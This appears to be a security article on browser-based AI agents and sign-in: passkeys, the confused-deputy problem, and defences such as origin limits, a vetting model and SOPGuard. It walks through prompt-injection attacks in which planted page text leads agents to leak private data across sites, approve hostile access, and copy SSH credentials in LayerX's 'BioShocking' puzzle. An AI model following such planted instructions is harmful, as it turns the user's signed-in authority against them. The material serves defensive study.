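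Across all the experiments, the service's check rejected the attack in all 70 runs and allowed every approval the user had requested. The agents still followed the planted note and often tried again after a rejection. The check passes the structural test for the pages it covers, because an attacker who controls the agent can obtain only what the user's task named. However, to use the check, a service has to know that an agent is driving the session and have a trustworthy way to learn what the user asked for. An attacker could also look for an unprotected page with the same effect.

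Rejecting the request didn't always end the danger. In 49 of 53 blocked consent attacks, the agent's final answer listed approving the access review as a next step, and a user who followed that advice would approve it themselves.

### How many sites still accept a password

In *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*, Bhardwaj and Sastry (2026) examined the 100,000 most popular websites on a list from March 2025. Of the sites they could scan, 11.3% supported passkeys. The share was 20% among the top 100 sites and 6.9% in the lower half of the list. Support was more common among banks and other financial services, at 312 of 847 (36.8%).

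Sites mostly offered passkeys alongside passwords and other methods. This matches a 2021 study by Ulqinaku and colleagues, which found that 23 of the top 100 sites supported security keys and that all 23 also accepted a weaker method. Most of those 23 sites made users set up the weaker method first.

The 11.3% includes sites that don't handle passkeys themselves but let people sign in through a company that does. Three-quarters of the sites with passkey support offered sign-in with Google. If someone uses that option, an attacker who gets into their Google account by any method, even one weaker than a passkey, can also get into their account on the site.

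These are counts of websites, and a few very large services have many of the users. More than 500 million Amazon customers use passkeys, according to the FIDO Alliance's *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in*. There seems to be no published figure for how many people with a passkey still have a working password on the same account. The share is probably high, since most sites keep the password by default.

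### Removing the fallbacks

OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), published on 30 April, announced an optional setting that removes the weaker ways into a ChatGPT account. The setting disables password login and recovery by email or text, and requires passkeys or physical security keys. OpenAI designed it mainly for people at higher risk, such as journalists and elected officials. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required it for individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted security specialists more permissive models.

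OpenAI's help page *Advanced Account Security* describes what replaces the old recovery methods. The user must register at least two passkeys or security keys, including one that works across devices, and save a set of recovery keys. Each recovery key works once, and the account stays locked for 48 hours after someone enters one. An attacker could still use a fake page to steal a recovery key, because it is text that a person can type, but the delay prevents the attacker from using it to get into the account immediately.

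This protection also increases the risk of permanent lockout. A user who loses every sign-in method and all the recovery keys may lose the account, because OpenAI's support staff can't reset the password or add a new passkey. That restriction also prevents an attacker from talking a support worker into making an exception. But a house fire that destroys a phone, a laptop and a printed list of recovery keys could lock out the real owner. Keeping a spare security key or a copy of the recovery keys somewhere else reduces that risk.

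The setting closes the downgrade and email-recovery routes into the ChatGPT account, but passwords and emailed codes work again if the user turns it off. It protects only the ChatGPT account, not the bank or email accounts that an agent visits. Protecting that account still matters because ChatGPT's cloud browser can stay signed in to other sites between tasks, and an intruder in the ChatGPT account might be able to use those sessions.

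Removing fallbacks doesn't stop a user from approving a hostile app or device on the genuine site. Preventing this requires limits on which apps and devices a user can approve, or a check like Hossen's.

Removing the password has another drawback for people who use agents, because most cloud agents can't sign in with a passkey. Anyone who wants an agent to pay bills overnight therefore has a reason to keep a password, which an attacker could phish.

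## What can an attacker do after a genuine sign-in?

Suppose the agent opens the real bank.example and the user signs in by approving a passkey with a fingerprint. The bank now treats every click the agent makes as the user's. If the agent then follows an instruction planted by an attacker, the attacker doesn't need a password, a code or a passkey. The agent can read statements, add a payee or change the contact address, because the user could.

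Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program that has authority for one purpose is tricked into using it for another. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. The compiler could write to a directory that also held the company's billing records, and users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

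A signed-in browser agent is in the same position as the compiler. According to Hossen, its authority comes from the session, the page determines its action, and nothing compares the two. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes this instruction to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't tell it that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and cannot detect that the request came from an email.

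### Reading one site from another

In an ordinary browser, the same-origin policy stops a hostile page from reading the user's bank page in another tab or frame. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) examines whether this still holds when an agent can read both pages. In January and February 2026, the researchers tested seven products: Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity's Comet. They asked each agent what it could see and do on harmless test pages they had built.

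Four of the seven agents (Atlas in its Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet) read content from other origins that a page had embedded in a frame. On Atlas, the researchers built a working attack that used this to steal data. The user asks for a summary of a page, and the page contains instructions for the agent to include the embedded content and enter the summary in a form. The form then sends the summary to the attacker.

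The attack let a hostile page steal data from a frame inside it, or a hostile frame steal data from the page around it. The second case is more worrying because many sites with private data carry advertisements, though they usually restrict how other sites can frame them. An advertisement beside someone's email could in principle collect the messages.

The other three products met the conditions for the same attack, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner didn't find an instruction that those agents would obey. They hadn't tried very hard, since their aim was to study the browsers' design. In their basic test, the user asked the agent to do what the page instructed, and Atlas complied while the other three refused.

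OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full prompt injection attack. That omission limits what the Atlas experiment shows about real attacks, but it doesn't answer the criticism of the design. In an ordinary browser, the barrier between sites is built into the software. Where an agent can read one site and type into another, the barrier is only as strong as the model's resistance to planted instructions.

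The researchers called the responses from Google, Microsoft and Brave thoughtful. Perplexity hadn't replied when the paper appeared, but the University of Washington later said that Perplexity had also declined the report and that Anthropic and Firefox hadn't responded.

Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read a password in a field that showed only dots. Atlas did this only when the user had let it use signed-in sites. According to Claude's output, it had read the page's DOM, where the password is ordinary text. The dots hide a password from someone looking at the screen, but not from software that reads the page's contents. This is why Claude has to stop reading the page before 1Password fills in a login.

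Claude for Chrome could also run its own scripts on a page and inside frames from other origins, which none of the other products did. An attacker who gained control of this ability could run code on the bank's real origin, where passkeys and domain matching offer little protection. The researchers demonstrated the ability by asking the agent to run scripts, and did not show an attack that triggered it.

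**Memory.** Comet combined facts from pages on different sites when the researchers asked about them later. A phisher could exploit this even if the agent refuses to sign in to a fake bank page. The page could list a false telephone number, without any planted instruction, and weeks later the agent might give that number to a user who asks how to reach the bank. In Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), a planted document similarly led an agent to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, though within a single conversation.

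### How often private data leaks

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents carry data between sites. In each run, the user gave the agent a task on a page with private information, such as a bank or pharmacy account. The user then gave it an ordinary task on a second site, where the attacker had planted text asking for that information. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

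Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked data in 99 of 150 runs across all pairs of sites. The rate depended heavily on the second site. Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs with an imitation of Google Forms, where the attacker wrote the whole page, but in 12 of 30 with an imitation of GitHub, where the attacker could only post text. BrowserOS, an open-source browser running GPT-5.4, leaked in 3% to 42% of runs on an imitation of Reddit, depending on the kind of data, but in at least 81% on the forms.

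A form probably works so well because the user has asked the agent to fill in fields. When the researchers removed the planted text, the agent leaked nothing if it visited the two pages one after the other. But when one page contained the other in a frame and the user asked for a summary of everything, BrowserOS copied the private data from one page to the other every time, even with no attacker involved.

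Most of the pages were synthetic, and the closed products were tested only three times on each pair of sites, so the exact rates may not carry over to real accounts. Still, the results are good evidence that the Washington study's concern is more than theoretical.

### What BioShocking took

In June 2026, the security company LayerX published an attack it called BioShocking, after a video game whose hero acts on a false picture of reality. It worked on all six products LayerX tried: Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Claude's Chrome extension.

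The user asks the agent to solve a puzzle on a web page. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, so the agent learns that normal rules don't apply. The last step is to fetch text from another page, which redirects to a code repository on GitHub, where the user is signed in. The agent copies login details from a file there and submits them to the attacker's page as the answer.

Several headlines made the attack sound like theft of saved passwords. TweakTown's *Security researchers trick AI browsers into revealing passwords using BioShock-inspired prompt injection* said the attack revealed "saved passwords". The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* said the browsers "handed over their users' passwords", although it explained further down that the test used a harmless text file. Horne's (2026) headline, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a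 shockingly simple approach*, can be read the same way.

The agents took login details for SSH, a system for signing in to remote computers, from an unprotected text file in what eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI* describes as a mock employer's repository. LayerX says the attacker got a username and password, but nothing came from a password manager or the browser's own password store. SecurityWeek's *‘BioShocking’ Attack Tricks AI Browsers Into Stealing Credentials* and Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, both described the test accurately.

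The weak points were a secret stored as plain text and an agent with access to the account that held it. Password managers had nothing to do with the leak, but a reader who believed the headlines might stop using one. A passkey on the GitHub account wouldn't have helped, because the user had already signed in to the real site.

LayerX gives this account of how the makers responded:

| Maker | Product | Date of report | Outcome |
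|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Perplexity | Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed without action |
| Fellou | Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No reply |
| Genspark | Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | No reply |
| Sigmabrowser | Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | No reply |
| Anthropic | Claude extension for Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Attempted a fix, which failed |

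LayerX published no success rates, so it isn't clear how reliably the attack worked on each product. A fix for this puzzle may not stop the next attack, since an attacker can invent another story in which the usual rules don't apply.

### Sessions that stay open

An attacker can misuse an agent's signed-in session only while it is live, so session length matters. ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps its sign-ins for later tasks until they expire or the user clears them. MacStories' reviewer signed in to two sites from an iPhone and found that the sessions were also available from a Mac, because they belong to the cloud browser rather than to either device.

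Staying signed in gives a user fewer chances to type the password into a fake page, because someone who signs in once a month sees fewer login requests than someone who signs in for every task. But it also leaves the account exposed for longer. An agent might take five minutes to pay an electricity bill, but if the bank session lasts 30 days, an instruction planted in any other task that month might also lead the agent to act in the bank account.

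Agents that work in the user's everyday browser may start with far more open sessions than those in a separate browser. OpenAI's desktop app has a built-in browser with its own cookies, while its Chrome extension can use the user's existing profile, tabs and sign-ins. The built-in browser is safer for a task that needs only one account, because the user signs in only to that account.

A misused session is generally less valuable to an attacker than a stolen password, but it is also harder to prevent with better login methods:

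| | Stolen password | Hijacked agent in a signed-in session |
|---|---|---|
| How long it works | Until the user changes the password | While the session lasts and the agent follows the attacker |
| Where it works | On any computer, and on other sites with the same password | In the agent's browser, on sites where it is signed in |
| Does a second factor help? | Often, because the site asks for it at sign-in | Not unless the site asks again |
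| How to stop it | Change the password and end the thief's sessions | Stop the task and sign the agent out |
| What may remain | Sessions and changes the thief has made | Payments, new payees and access given to other apps |

A few minutes in a session can be enough to gain lasting control, so the actions in the last row can erase much of the difference. Hossen's hijacked agent granted an outside app access that would survive the end of the session, and in Zenity's vault attack the agent changed the account password.

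Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that a copied session cookie opens an account without the password or the second factor. A thief could use the cookie on another computer, unless the site ties it to one device. The agent's clicks don't normally reveal the cookie, so the thief would have to break into the cloud browser or run a script on a site that lets scripts read the cookie.

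The user can sign the agent out of a site by clearing the site's data in ChatGPT's cloud browser settings. Some sites also list a user's open sessions and let the user end any of them, as OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT* describes for ChatGPT accounts. Notebookcheck's claim that the agent can't be signed out from the website is therefore not true of every site. After a suspected theft, ending the session at the site is safer, because clearing the cloud browser's data deletes only its own copy of the cookie, and a thief's copy might still work.

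### What the replies enforce

Browser makers and websites can limit what a hijacked agent can do in several ways. Most combine a software-enforced rule with a decision that a model or a person can get wrong.

| Reply | Structural part | Behavioural part |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on which sites the agent may use | The browser blocks sites outside the set | A model decides which sites belong in it |
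| A separate model that vets actions | The vetting model never sees the raw page | Its verdict on each action |
| Confirmations | The agent pauses at sites on a fixed list | Spotting other risky steps, and the user's answer |
| Logged-out mode | There is no session to misuse | The user's choice to leave this mode |
| Fresh authentication | The site refuses the act without new proof | The user's approval, if the prompt doesn't name the act |

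Suppose the user has asked the agent to pay the electricity bill. An attacker has placed a message inside the real power.example account saying that the company has a new bank account number.

**Origin sets.** Chrome's Agent Origin Sets limit the agent to sites that relate to the task. Parker describes two lists for each session, one of origins the agent can only read and one of origins where it can also click and type. If an advertisement's origin is on neither list, the browser doesn't send the advertisement's frame to the model, so the model can't leak its contents or follow instructions in it. Before the agent opens a new origin, a model that hasn't seen any untrusted web content decides whether the task calls for it. A fixed rule also restricts web addresses that the agent writes itself to known public ones, because an attacker could otherwise make the agent put stolen data into an address.

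This should stop an agent that is paying a bill from opening the user's signed-in email or code repositories, as happened in BioShocking. It wouldn't stop the attack that uses a false account number, because the task needs both power.example and bank.example. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also note that it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are relevant and how well this decision resists malicious input.

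Chrome launched with a simpler version that tracked only the list of sites where the agent may both read and act. That may be why Gemini could still read frames from other origins in the Washington tests a few weeks later. Berschadski (2026) described the limit on origins again in August, in *Future Mode Part 2*, but didn't say whether Google had added the read-only list.

Chrome's User Alignment Critic, a vetting model, checks each planned action without access to the web page and vetoes any that don't serve the user's goal. The main model then has to plan again, and after repeated vetoes it can hand control back to the user. Sending the user's emails to a stranger would clearly fail this check. Paying a bill into an attacker's account, presented as the power company's new one, might pass, because the user's goal is to pay the bill and the critic has no information about where the account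 number came from.

Chrome also runs a classifier that checks every page for planted instructions. Wang and colleagues tested five such detectors, though not Google's, and none had both few misses and few false alarms. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of pages with planted text but wrongly flagged 6% to 44% of clean pages, depending on the site. BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of pages with planted text.

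Google tests its defences with automated attacks and offers up to $20,000 to outsiders who break through them. Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives a figure for how often attacks succeed, so the public cannot tell how much the critic or the origin limits reduce the risk.

Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent opens any banking or medical site on a fixed list. For purchases and messages, a model has to recognise that the step is important, so Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" first. ChatGPT also asks for confirmation in the chat before bookings and payments. LayerX argues that a simple confirmation question before the agent copied data from GitHub would have stopped its attack.

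A confirmation prompt might have stopped the fraud if the user had read it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that people often miss or ignore warnings, and that frequent prompts make them less careful. A careful user has some chance of catching the electricity bill fraud if the prompt shows the payee's name and account number, but no chance if it only says "Pay the bill?" Chrome's browsing history also marks the pages that the agent opened, which helps the user work out afterwards what went wrong.

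**Logged-out modes.** An agent without a signed-in session can't use the user's authority, whatever it clicks, so this protection passes the structural test for the user's accounts. OpenAI's cloud browser worked this way at launch, before it could sign in to sites. Atlas's Agent Mode can also run without the user's sign-ins, but the signed-in setting stays on once the user has switched to it. Claude for Chrome takes a narrower approach and blocks some sensitive sites, such as banks.

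An agent that is kept logged out can't pay a bill. OpenAI dropped this restriction on its cloud browser after less than two months, presumably because many of the tasks people want to delegate need an account. A logged-out agent is still a good choice for research or comparing prices, where being signed in adds risk and little benefit.

The website can also require fresh authentication, asking a signed-in user to prove their identity again before a risky action such as adding a payee. If the proof is a fingerprint, a hijacked agent can't complete the action alone. Roesner and Kohlbrenner similarly recommend that browsers reserve certain actions for a real person.

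A site can ask for new proof of identity before a risky act, but how much this helps depends on the proof it accepts. If the site asks for the password again and the user has given the agent standing permission to fill it in, the agent may pass the check without the user. If the site emails a code, an agent with access to the inbox can read it. A passkey avoids both problems, but the user's passkey usually doesn't work in a cloud browser. The site must also ask for proof before each risky act. If one approval covers the next ten minutes, an attacker can wait for the user to approve something legitimate and then act within that time.

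An ordinary passkey prompt doesn't show what action the user is approving, so the user may approve a new payee by mistake. Secure Payment Confirmation shows the payee and the amount, but the user must still know who the right payee is.

### Keeping track of where data came from

Wang and colleagues tested their own defence, SOPGuard, which applies the same-origin policy to agents. It labels everything the agent reads with the origin of the page. When the agent is about to type text into a page on another origin, SOPGuard stops it and asks the user. In BrowserOS, this reduced the leak rates above to zero, including in the tests with embedded frames. Tasks took 2% to 6% longer, and the researchers found no significant drop in the number completed.

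Despite the zero, the protection isn't fully structural. Software labels text that the agent copies directly, but when the agent summarises or recalculates something, the model works out which sources it used. The stronger models' labels overlapped with the correct ones by at least 95% on average, but an attacker who controlled the model could make it leave a label out. The user can also approve a transfer that they should refuse. SOPGuard checks only what the agent types into other sites, so it wouldn't prevent a hijacked agent from pressing "Approve" or deleting files within one account.

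Hossen's check at the service would catch the unwanted approval, because the user did not name it in the task. The check resembles the remedy in the subtitle of Hardy's paper on the confused deputy, "why capabilities might have been invented". A capability is a reference that identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. If the Tymshare user had had to supply a capability for the output file, the compiler could not have written to the billing records on the user's behalf, because the user had no capability for them.

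A session cookie gives a request the user's full authority, whether the user or an attacker came up with it. A token that allowed only one payment to the power company's known account would leave a hijacked agent with little to misuse, but the bank would have to offer such a token, and the user would have to name the right account.
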